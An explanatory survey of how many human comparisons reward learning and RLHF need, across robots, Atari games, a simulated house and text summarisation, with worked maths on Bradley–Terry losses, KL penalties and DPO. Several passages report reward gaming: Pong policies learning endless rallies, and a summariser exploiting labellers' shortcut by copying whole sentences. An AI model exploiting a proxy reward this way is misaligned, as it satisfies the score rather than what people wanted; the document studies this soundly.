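# How many human judgments reward learning needs, by domain and type of task

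## How a reward is learned from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In an arcade game, the rules supply that number. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply, and a system can exploit the gaps in a formula that only roughly fits the goal. Reward learning replaces the formula with human judgments. People choose the better of two outputs, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the system in training, called the *policy*, learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two research groups that introduced it independently in 2011. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled it up to deep neural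 networks, and it later became a standard stage in training chat assistants, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Human time is the main expense in reward learning. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds to compare two short video clips, but comparing two texts can take minutes. Published projects have used from tens to millions of comparisons, partly because they differ in how they use each judgment after collecting it.

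### From one judgment to a trained policy

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed labellers Reddit posts, such as a request for tips before a first date at the beach, with two short summaries of each. They asked which summary better conveyed the post to a reader who would see nothing else, and released 64,832 of these comparisons. Their reward model started as a language model already trained on human-written examples to summarise Reddit posts. They added a final layer that turns the model's internal representation of a post and its summary into a single number, the score.

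The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for inferring strength from paired contests, links scores to choices. If $r(x,A)$ is the score of summary A for post $x$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a chance of one half, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only differences count. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, comparisons therefore cannot fix the absolute level of the scores: adding ten to every summary changes no prediction. Training minimises the logistic loss, averaged over all comparisons:

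$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,\text{chosen})-r(x,\text{rejected})\big).$$

An example with invented numbers shows one update. Suppose the reward model scores a summary on only two features, the number of the post's main points it covers and the number of made-up facts it contains. The score is a weighted sum, with starting weights of 0.5 per point covered and 0 per made-up fact. Summary A covers two points and has no made-up facts, so it scores 1.0. Summary B covers three points and has one made-up fact, so it scores 1.5. The model gives a probability of $\sigma(1.0-1.5)=0.38$ that the labeller prefers A. The labeller picks A, so the loss is $-\ln 0.38 = 0.97$. Each weight changes by the step size (say 0.5), times the probability the model gave B (0.62), times A's count minus B's on that feature (−1 for both). Both weights drop by 0.31, to 0.19 and −0.31. A now scores 0.38 and B 0.26, which raises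 the probability for A to 53% and lowers the loss to 0.63.

One judgment changed the score of every summary that makes something up, not just B, so a few thousand comparisons can teach a model to score millions of outputs. But the update also cut the weight on coverage, which the labeller may well have valued, because we can't tell from a single choice which of B's two differences the labeller disliked. Only comparisons in which the two features do not increase together can settle that, and real reward models have many more features to separate. Liu and colleagues list representations of 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3. Each judgment also changes the weights less as the model's predictions improve. If the model had already given A a 95% chance, the same judgment would have moved each weight by 0.025.

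The same method applies to other outputs. For robots and games, Christiano and colleagues compared clips of one to two seconds and scored each clip by summing the predicted rewards at each step. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to pick the best of four texts, so that they judged more options for each prompt they read. The researchers counted each pick as one comparison in their totals.

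People struggle to score outputs consistently, so comparing two outputs can be more practical even though a comparison yields at most one bit of information, less than a score out of ten can carry. Ziegler and colleagues saw this inconsistency in early trials, and found on synthetic tasks that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Christiano and colleagues used a simulated rater that knew the true reward. On robot tasks, learning from its comparisons worked much better than learning from the exact reward totals, probably because the totals vary so widely in size, while on Atari games neither method was consistently better. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports that two language models judging a simulated lander both ranked more accurately than they scored. The stronger model's scores clustered at 0 and 9, so half the pairs derived from them were ties. Comparisons can also be noisy.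 *SoliReward* (2025), which studies reward models for generated video, notes that raters must choose arbitrarily between two candidates of similar quality, though it finds that rating scales are also noisy at their borderlines. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong.

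After fitting the reward model, the team can train the policy without further human judgments. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million of these rounds on tasks for which people had supplied as few as 5,000 comparisons.

So much practice against an imperfect score is risky, and nearly every language project therefore subtracts a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point:

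$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes text $y$ in answer to $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, a text that has become 100 times more likely than it was under the starting policy loses 0.46 points, on a scale where the starting policy's scores have a standard deviation of 1. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. The second effect matters for label counts because a reward model that only has to be right near the starting policy has less to learn. The penalty also holds off overoptimisation, in which the score rises while true quality falls. In Ziegler's style tasks,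 the penalty kept the text coherent, so labellers needed to judge only the style.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to use the same comparisons without a separate reward model. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective has a known form: the starting policy's probabilities, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled to sum to one. Turned around, the equation gives the reward in terms of the policy, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{start}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to one prompt are compared, so the policy's own probabilities can stand in for the scores in the logistic loss:

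$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{chosen} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{rejected} \mid x)}\right).$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the policy to reduce this loss, without scoring new outputs or using reinforcement learning. It did as well as or better than the two-stage method on summaries and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

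The number of labels needed depends on the training method as well as the task, and a simpler method does not always need fewer. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case where the true reward depends on few features and the two-stage method needs significantly fewer comparisons than DPO. It also shows that either method can perform better when the models cannot represent the truth exactly. In experiments with a simulated rater, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, could not make any method without a reward model competitive with their best method that used one.

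### Four meanings of "enough"

When a paper reports that some number of comparisons was enough, it may have any of four tests in mind.

The easiest test to pass is whether the reward model beats chance. Researchers measure pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons on which the model picks the output the rater picked. A coin toss scores 50%, and because raters disagree, the practical ceiling is well below 100%. High accuracy does not guarantee a good policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives the policy's likely outputs nearly equal scores. Their lower bound on training time scales inversely with the cube root of the variance of those scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold.

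Many papers instead compare the trained policy with the policy before training. They report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which people, or a model used in their place, prefer the trained policy's output. Improving on the starting policy can take very little data. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), a small classifier learns from a few labelled comparisons and then labels the rest of the training data. The trained policy's win rate over the starting policy began to rise once the classifier had about 100 labels.

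Matching a policy trained on the true reward is harder. Researchers can test for this only where they know the true reward and hide it from the learner, as in a video game, a physics simulator or an experiment with a simulated rater. They can't run the test when the goal is to satisfy real human preferences, because there is no such policy to compare against.

Finally, a data set may be called large enough when more labels stop helping. Testing this takes several training runs on different amounts of data, and the result can depend on whether one measures the reward model's accuracy or the policy's win rate.

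The same comparisons can pass one of these tests and fail another, as four sets of human labels show.

| Study and task | Human comparisons | Policy beats its start | Policy matches true-reward training | Further labels stop helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots | 700 per task | Yes | Nearly | No: 1,400 simulated labels did slightly better |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari games | 5,500 per game | Yes, on most games | On some games | No on Breakout, with simulated labels |
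| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful story continuations | 5,000 | Yes, 88% win rate | No true reward to test against | Yes: 20,000 did no better |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | about 64,000 | Yes | No true reward to test against | No: reward-model accuracy still rising |

Stiennon and colleagues collected enough human comparisons of Reddit summaries to train a better summariser. People preferred summaries from their smaller policy, trained with the learned reward, to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on written examples. More comparisons still made the reward model more accurate. Its accuracy rose by about 1.1 percentage points with each doubling from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, with no sign that the next doubling would add less.

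In Ziegler's sentiment task, 5,000 comparisons from human labellers worked as well as 20,000. A parallel experiment replaced the labellers with a sentiment classifier, which provided a known reward to aim at. There the policy needed 20,000 to 60,000 simulated labels to come close to the results of training on that reward directly. The two experiments differ in model size as well as in rater, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but 5,000 labels would be too few by a factor of four or more under this stricter test. The plateau in the human experiment may also partly reflect limited policy training, which can hide the benefit of extra labels. In the simulated experiment, the policies still fell well short of the best achievable reward after the usual two million training episodes, and longer training closed most of the gap.

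### Labels used and labels needed

Most published figures count the comparisons a project collected. If the project reached its goal, that count is an upper bound on what it needed, and often a loose one. Ziegler and colleagues used 20,000 comparisons in one run of their style task, but another run showed that 5,000 or fewer were enough. Their totals also include comparisons gathered to check progress, and repeat labels, since one query in twenty went to five different labellers. Commercial projects can exceed what they need by even more. Lambert describes contracts in which teams throw out much of the early data for poor quality, and thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of comparisons never reach a final model.

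A better method can lower the upper bound on how many labels a task needs. Asghari and colleagues used fewer than 20,000 simulated labels to match a conventional run on 200,000, mainly by labelling the policy's outputs as it improved and choosing informative pairs. The starting model and the rater also affect how many labels are needed. On Christiano's robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, so a task may need more human labels than simulated ones.

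The number of comparisons a project used is also an upper bound on the number needed only for the goal the project reached. On the Atari game Q*bert, 5,500 human comparisons did not get the policy past the first level, so that figure puts no upper limit on what the game requires. In Ziegler's work on summarizing Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time after 60,000 comparisons, but the policy had mostly learned to copy whole sentences, perhaps because labellers were using copying as a quick check for accuracy. Those comparisons were enough to produce summaries the labellers preferred, but not what the researchers meant by good summaries, and more labels of the same kind might never have been enough for that.

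To find out how many comparisons a task needs, researchers have to train on less data until the result gets worse, and even then a single failure can mislead. Ziegler's policy for vivid description did badly with 2,500 comparisons, which the team attributed to randomness in training. Their 60,000-comparison policy for Reddit posts beat the 30,000-comparison one only 40% of the time. Many well-known figures have not been tested against smaller amounts of data at all. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in under an hour of human time, but that success doesn't show whether 450 would have been enough.

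## What the learner knows at the start, in robots and video games

A robot can learn a usable reward from fewer than a hundred human comparisons if its designers have already decided what the reward may depend on. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), the reward for driving a simulated car was a weighted sum of four features, quantities that the researchers had chosen and knew how to compute, so the comparisons only had to settle the four weights. With the speed fixed and only the steering left to learn, about 70 comparisons from people were enough for safe and sensible driving. On a ball-tossing task, with features such as the ball's greatest height and its distance from a basket, the weights had roughly settled after about 100. Both figures are based on the researchers' interpretation of the results, since nobody knows a real person's true weights.

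Doubling all four weights doesn't change any ranking, so only their proportions matter, which leaves three unknowns. Each comparison rules out the weights that would have ranked the pair the other way. If raters made no mistakes and every question split the remaining possibilities in half, ten answers would cut them to about a thousandth ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$), roughly enough to place each of the three unknowns within a tenth of its range ($10 \times 10 \times 10 = 1{,}000$). With 20 features, the same precision would take about 63 perfect answers. Real counts are higher because people make mistakes and many pairs repeat what earlier answers have settled. A later version of the driving study, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), found that randomly chosen pairs did poorly because of this repetition.

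The counts fall further when there is less to learn. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), people taught a physical robot to play mini golf using 15 comparisons for each reward model. The reward depended on two features, the speed and angle of the shot, which were all the robot could vary. A weighted sum of these features can favour shots further left or further right, but not a target in the middle. A more flexible reward, fitted to the same number of answers, predicted people's choices better and produced shots they rated more highly. *CRED* (2026) used only six comparisons per task and then ran the learned rewards on physical robots. However, its participants followed instructions that the researchers had written to define a correct reward, rather than expressing their own preferences.

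These counts leave out the work of designing the features, and collecting more comparisons doesn't add a feature that nobody thought of. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) used people's answers to learn one extra feature, which improved predictions, but warned that learning all the features this way might take too much data. Learning can also begin from partial knowledge of the features. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) used what a robot had already learned from a person to identify which features were still unclear. In simulation, aiming comparisons at those features beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when few comparisons were available.

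### Learning the reward from raw observations

Christiano and colleagues replaced hand-made features with a neural network that learned the reward from the policy's observations, which were measurements such as positions and velocities for simulated robots and screen images for Atari games. They also removed hints about the goal. In the standard robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad. The team replaced these endings with a penalty that the learner had to discover, and blacked out the score on the Atari screens.

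The contractors who rated the clips, by contrast, read a one- or two-sentence description of each task. For a one-legged hopping robot, they were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, using height as a tie-breaker. They could also declare a tie or skip a pair they couldn't judge. With clips of about 1.5 seconds, the 700 human comparisons for each of the eight robot tasks took under an hour.

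On the four-legged "Ant" robot, human labels clearly outperformed simulated ones. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this instruction worked better than the upright bonus in the task's official reward, which the simulated rater used. A sentence of instructions can therefore substitute for some extra labels. The comparison between human and simulated labels is rough, however, because each task had only one run with human labels, while the results for each simulated setting were averaged over five runs. One of the researchers also labelled two of the eight tasks because time was short.

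The robot tasks would probably have needed fewer than 700 comparisons if the researchers had assumed more about the rewards. The true rewards are all simple quadratic formulas of the robot's measurements, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler reward model would have been enough for these tasks. They used a network with two layers of 64 units, which has 4,096 weights between those layers alone, so that the same method could learn rewards with no simple formula. That generality accounts for part of the increase from 70 comparisons to 700. Earlier experiments by Akrour and colleagues used hand-made features and asked people to judge whole runs. The new experiments took about 100 times as many comparisons, but less than ten times as much human time.

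Atari games took 5,500 human comparisons each, nearly eight times as many as the robot tasks. The reward model's input was four stacked images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, instead of a short list of measurements. The games are also harder to play, so the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of using images. On BeamRider and Pong, training with 3,300 simulated labels matched or nearly matched training on the true reward. With simulated labels, the policy reached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Q\*bert, and never reached it on Breakout and Space Invaders, though it improved a lot.

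Human labels on most games did as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. They often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels, which makes 5,500 human comparisons equivalent to about 3,300 simulated ones. The researchers suggest three reasons for the gap: mistakes, disagreement between contractors who labelled the same run, and bursts of labelling that left some stages of training with few labels. On Q\*bert, where human labels failed to get the policy past the first level, they suspect that short clips are confusing for people to judge. The simulated rater avoided this problem because it read the score directly. On the racing game Enduro, training on human labels worked better than training on the game's own score. A policy that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

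The team also taught behaviours for which no reward existed. Besides the 900 comparisons for backflips, they used 800 to make a two-legged robot run on one leg and about 1,300 to make a car in Enduro keep level with the traffic. The researchers labelled these clips themselves, so the figures come from raters who knew exactly what they wanted and how the method worked.

### Which parts of the method saved labels

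Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of their method one at a time, using 700 simulated labels on the robot tasks and about 5,500 on the Atari games. On the robot tasks, results were much worse when the simulated rater compared single moments instead of clips, and the researchers concluded that matching the original results would take significantly more comparisons. The learner gets more from each comparison when clips are longer, but less from each frame. People need some time to grasp what a clip shows, and beyond that point their judging time grows in proportion to its length. The team therefore chose the shortest clips for which judging time was proportional to length.

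Choosing which pairs to label helped less. The standard method trained three reward models and requested labels for the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, picking pairs at random worked better.

Collecting all the labels at the start of training seriously hurt performance. A reward model trained only on early behaviour misses part of the true reward, and the policy then finds behaviour that was not in the early clips. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. Labels collected throughout training can correct such behaviour once it appears, so 5,500 labels would have been less useful if they had all been collected at the start.

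The researchers had little reason to reduce the number of labels further. They estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in one Atari run. Labels cost this little only when an untrained person can judge each clip in a few seconds.

### Demonstrations and first guesses at the reward

On some games, comparisons alone fail because the policy never does anything worth preferring. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must complete a long series of correct moves before scoring. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues gave the learner recordings of an expert playing each of nine games, usually three to seven episodes per game. The policy first imitated the expert, and the team then trained a reward model on comparisons in the usual way. They tried totals of 1,133, 1,700,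 3,400 and 6,800 comparisons, mostly from a simulated rater, with human raters for the two largest amounts.

In Montezuma's Revenge and another exploration game, Private Eye, the policy made no progress from comparisons alone, however many it received. On Q\*bert, about 1,100 simulated comparisons with demonstrations gave better results than 6,800 without them. At the researchers' rate of 750 labels an hour, a person would need about nine hours to make 6,800 comparisons and an hour and a half to make 1,100. The Q\*bert demonstrations add about 84 minutes of play, so the total time for labeling and play falls from about nine hours to three. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

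A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, helped considerably, and half did about as well as the full set. A program could also use the recordings to create labels without a rater, by pairing a clip of the expert with a clip of the beginner and marking the expert's as better. These automatic labels helped on the three games where exploration was hardest but hurt on Breakout, where the expert had missed the best strategy. On Enduro, demonstrations of any kind held the policy back.

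Human comparisons were clearly worse than simulated ones on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, raters penalized the character's deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the policy became passive.

Ibarz and colleagues also made an early attempt at pretraining, building the reward model partly from a network already trained to recognise everyday objects in small photographs. They hoped the model would then need fewer labels to interpret the screen. The pretraining helped slightly on a few games. Such photographs have little in common with Atari screens, so the result is better evidence against pretraining on unrelated images than against pretraining in general.

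A learner can also begin with a rough guess at the reward itself. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, kept such a guess fixed and used comparisons only to learn a correction:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r'(s,a).$$

Here $r_0$ is the initial guess at the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $r'$ is the learned correction. The guess might be a hand-written formula (the closer the arm is to the object, the better), a reward function written by the language model GPT-5, or a reward inferred from 50 demonstrations. With a simulated rater and the same labelling schedule, all three beat learning from comparisons alone. GPT-5's reward function did best on simulated manipulation tasks, but on one walking task, learning was slower with it than with a simple hand-written hint about staying upright. On a button-pressing task, success stalled at 20% when a reward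 learned from demonstrations was retrained on comparisons, but reached 100% when the same reward was used with a separate correction.

### Open-ended instructions in a simulated house

An Atari reward model has to learn one goal, but the one in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) was meant to judge an agent's response to any request a person might make in a simulated house full of toys and furniture. A request might be to put a tissue roll in the bathtub or say what colour a chest is. The reward model started from the network of an agent that had already learned to imitate people playing together in the house. DeepMind still collected 5,104,000 human labels on 364,690 episodes, most of them five minutes long, for a total of about 30,000 hours of recorded play.

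Raters watched one session at a time and marked the moments when the agent made progress or a mistake, about 14 per episode. They did not compare sessions side by side because free-form sessions with different rooms, conversations and requests are hard to compare. The reward model learned to score a session higher after a positive mark than before it, using the same logistic loss as for ordinary comparisons. Each mark is therefore a comparison between two moments in one recording, and probably takes less work to make than a comparison of two recordings.

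In live sessions, people judged the trained agent successful 89% of the time, which was 93% of the rate for human players in the same role. It succeeded significantly more often than the agent trained only by imitation. An agent trained instead on exact, programmed rewards for six kinds of task did poorly on people's own requests. The breadth of those requests is thus a likely reason for collecting so many judgments, but the experiment doesn't show that it required five million marks. Even for the single task of building towers, the team collected and labelled 55,000 episodes in one round and 66,000 in the next. Each round produced a better agent, and the second agent outscored people. Abramson and colleagues wrote that the effect of the amount of data on performance still needed study. They also expected that large models pretrained on internet data might greatly reduce the amount needed.

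### Physical robots with pretrained models

Recent robot experiments let us examine that prediction, though few use human raters. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most robotics work on preferences still relies on a simulated rater because human raters cost too much.

In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) used 100 human comparisons in total to train a reward model for three tasks on a physical humanoid robot: packing an object in a box, inserting a bottle into a cup carrier, and passing a plate from one hand to the other. They started from Gemini Robotics On-Device, a model that Google DeepMind had already trained to turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. After two rounds of practice scored by the reward model, the success rate rose from 93% to 100% on the box, from 70% to 98% on the bottle and from 53% to 96% on the plate.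 The project did not establish that 100 comparisons was the minimum needed.

Most of the detail in the reward came from a rubric and a pretrained model, which a single expert corrected by comparing runs. For each of about 200 recorded runs, the language model GPT-5.5 received still frames and a rubric that listed the stages of the task and the failures that must score zero. It produced 12 alternative sets of frame-by-frame scores for each run. The researchers kept the sets whose totals agreed with as many of the expert's choices as possible, and trained the final reward model on them. Each run appeared in about one comparison, and two runs with 12 sets each allow 144 combinations. The expert's choice excluded only the combinations in which the losing run scored higher, so it excluded none if the model's scores already ranked the pair correctly.

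In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) taught a physical robot arm to fold shorts, lay a table, serve toast and put a cube in a chosen bowl. They used a pretrained vision-language model for the reward and a pretrained robot policy. People compared between 239 and 325 pairs of recordings per task, judging each pair on several qualities, such as speed, hygiene and damage to the toast. The 295 pairs for the toast task yielded 1,477 judgments. One overall preference per pair would have taken about 1.85 times as long to collect as each of these judgments, so the 295 pairs took roughly as much human time as 800 ordinary comparisons.

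The resulting policies succeeded 75% of the time on average. With only overall preferences on the same number of pairs, the average was 33%, hardly better than the 31% from imitating demonstrations alone. Three to six times as many overall preferences raised it only to 34%. With 20 trials per task and method, small differences mean little, but the gap to 75% is large. In the toast task, one run might use the robot's fingers instead of the spatula, and another might use the spatula but drop the toast. The pretrained models evidently couldn't infer from an overall preference which fault had determined the choice.

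A physical robot can learn from human judgments without any comparisons, as in *How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), though the labelling there was dense. One expert scored 50 to 200 demonstrated peeling strokes for each kind of produce, grading the peel's thickness twice for every second of movement and then giving each stroke an overall mark. Training on these scores improved performance by up to 40%.

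### Fewer comparisons, or other work?

The totals are easier to weigh beside the other human work that each project used.

| Study and task | Starting point | Human judgments | Other human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, simulated driving | Four hand-made features | About 70 | Designing the features |
| Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots | Robot measurements, untrained networks | 700 per task | Short written instructions |
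| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | Screen images, untrained networks | 5,500 per game | Short written instructions |
| Abramson and colleagues, simulated house | Agent trained by imitation | 5.1 million marks | Recorded games between people |
| Torne and colleagues, serving toast | Pretrained reward model and policy | 1,477, on 295 pairs | 148 demonstrations |
| Chen and colleagues, humanoid robot | Pretrained reward model and policy | 100 for three tasks | Six hours of remote operation, written rubrics |

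Chen and colleagues used about 33 comparisons per task, fewer than the 700 used for a simulated robot in 2017, but each task took more human time. An operator in a virtual-reality headset spent two hours steering the humanoid through each task, whereas the 700 comparisons took less than an hour.

Not all of those hours should count as labelling, because demonstrations also show the policy how to move. The simulated robots of 2017 could practise from scratch until they happened on good behaviour, which isn't practical for a physical humanoid. Even with a perfect reward, Chen and colleagues would have needed some way to get the robot started. The rubrics more clearly shift work away from labelling, since they state in words what would otherwise have to be learned from comparisons.

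A fair test of pretraining would keep the task and the labels the same and change only the starting model. Chen and colleagues come closest. They repeated the procedure with π0.5, a robot model with public weights, using the same demonstrations and the same reward model, and so the same 100 comparisons. On the plate task, π0.5 improved from 5% to 30%, while the Gemini model improved from 53% to 96%. The benefit of a fixed number of comparisons therefore depends heavily on the policy being trained. But the Gemini model was already 48 points ahead before the first round of practice, so most of its final lead came from pretraining and demonstrations rather than better use of the labels. Because both models were trained with the same reward model, the experiment also can't show how many comparisons a reward model without pretraining would have needed.

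Low counts are also possible without pretraining. In two simulated tasks, Torne and colleagues trained both networks from scratch, on exact measurements instead of images, and used only 70 and 100 pairs, with two to five judgments per pair. They had 200 to 300 demonstrations to start from. The policies succeeded in 84% of attempts on one task and 100% on the other. The reward model received the positions of objects directly, so it did not have to learn to interpret images. Pretraining is supposed to reduce that same work for a robot with cameras.

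Another way to avoid comparisons is to record only whether each run succeeded and treat every success as better than every failure. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes this as common in recent work on robot reward models. Twenty successes and 30 failures make 600 pairs from 50 labels, but the pairs don't show which of two successes was more careful. The method also needs enough successes and enough failures. In one large robot data set, only three tasks had enough successes and enough runs overall to be usable.

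The strongest case for a real reduction in human labelling is a reward model that many projects share. *RoboReward* (2026) trained such models on large collections of recordings from real robots, so that a new task could start with a reward and no new comparisons. In training on a physical robot, the larger model, with 8 billion parameters, gave better results than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and narrowed the gap to rewards supplied by people, but did not close it. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) notes that general reward models still tend to need fine-tuning for each task, which can take eight hours on one graphics processor. The labelling is done once, for the shared data set, so the amount per task falls with every robot that uses it.

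## How long and how hard the judged text is, from style to summaries

Some text tasks seem to take far more human comparisons than others, even though a language model learns a great deal from pretraining. Ziegler and colleagues came close to a controlled test of this by using one method, one pretrained model (the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2) and one labelling company for two kinds of task. In the style tasks, the policy received 32 to 64 tokens from a book (a token is a word or part of a word) and added 24 more. Labellers picked the happiest continuation or, in a separate task, the most vividly descriptive. In the summary tasks, the policy received up to 500 tokens of a Reddit post or news article and wrote a summary of up to 75 tokens.

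On style, 5,000 comparisons did about as well as 20,000 for both description and happiness. Results were also almost the same whether people labelled only the starting policy's outputs (offline collection) or kept labelling as the policy changed (online collection).

For summaries, the team trained policies online on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 comparisons, and one offline on 60,000. Labellers then compared the online 60,000-comparison policy with each alternative on 1,024 texts.

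| Alternative | Labellers preferred the 60,000 policy: Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 comparisons, online | 79% | 47% |
| 30,000 comparisons, online | 40% | 62% |
| 60,000 comparisons, offline | 64% | 65% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| Human-written summary | 96% | 84% |

More data did not reliably give a better policy. On news, the 60,000-comparison policy lost narrowly to the one trained on a quarter as much. On Reddit posts, it lost to the 30,000-comparison policy by more than chance in the judging would explain, since with 1,024 texts chance moves a percentage by about 1.5 points. That loss may still have nothing to do with the labels, because training runs vary considerably and the team found it too expensive to repeat them with human labellers. ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, rose with data on Reddit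 posts (averages of 10.1, 11.0 and 11.2) but was highest at 15,000 comparisons on news (29.6, then 27.0 and 28.7). Ziegler and colleagues used twelve times as many comparisons for summaries as they needed for style, but they did not show that summaries need that many.

The case for online collection is somewhat stronger. The preference for the online policy on Reddit posts is 71% in the paper's text but 64% in its results table. Even 64% is a clear win, and the news result is almost the same.

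### How the summaries became copies

Copying was even more common on news (98% of the time) than on Reddit posts (71%). It made the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries made only statements that the source supported, compared with 6 of each from the starting policy. The researchers had instructed labellers to penalise invented information but gave no instructions about copying. The starting policy occasionally copied, and because those summaries were accurate, training reinforced copying.

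That explains why copying beat the starting policy, but not why labellers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to a person's summary of it 97% of the time. The researchers suspected that some labellers simply checked for copying, and the agreement figures fit this, though they come from small samples. Labellers who share a shortcut will agree with each other more than with someone who reads the whole post. On Reddit summaries, two labellers picked the same option out of four 46% of the time, while a labeller and a researcher did so 38% of the time. On the happiness task, two labellers agreed 38% of the time, and a labeller and a researcher agreed 44% of the time.

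The team also trained a policy that had first learned from human-written summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, it copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news. But it paraphrased badly, often swapping names, and only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries were accurate. Labellers preferred the copying policy, which was more truthful, 80% of the time on Reddit posts and 74% on news.

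### A similar number of comparisons, collected with more care

Stiennon and colleagues used only slightly more comparisons of Reddit summaries than Ziegler's largest run, but their labellers gave copied sentences low ratings on the same kind of post. To fix the mismatch between what labellers rewarded and what researchers wanted, the team sent out comparisons in large batches instead of while the model was training, paid labellers to complete a training course, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Before seeing a post, each labeller wrote down what the two summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have hidden. On a sample of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

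Label quality can't explain all of the improvement, because the new policies were also larger, at 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and started from a model trained on human-written summaries. Starting from such a model had reduced copying in Ziegler's experiments too. Still, two projects with nearly equal label counts produced very different summarisers, so the count alone is a poor guide to what the labels will produce.

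Making the comparisons this carefully took thousands of labeller hours. Even if the total was only 2,000 hours, each comparison took almost two minutes on average, compared with a few seconds for a pair of Christiano's video clips.

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, to compare the benefit of more labels with that of a larger model. Each doubling of the model added about 1.8 percentage points of pairwise accuracy, and each doubling of the data added about 1.1. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000, which is three doublings, therefore raised accuracy by about 3.3 points. Those 56,000 extra judgments work out to roughly 17,000 per point. A model four times larger gained about 3.6 points from the same labels. These rates hold only within the range they tested, and the gains have a limit, since the 6.7-billion-parameter model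 trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single person.

The comparisons were also useful outside Reddit. With no labels on news, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with people's choices between news summaries 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). The policy's news summaries were almost as good as those of a model of the same size trained on human-written news summaries. Much of what the reward model learned evidently applies to summaries in general, so a second summary task may need very few labels of its own.

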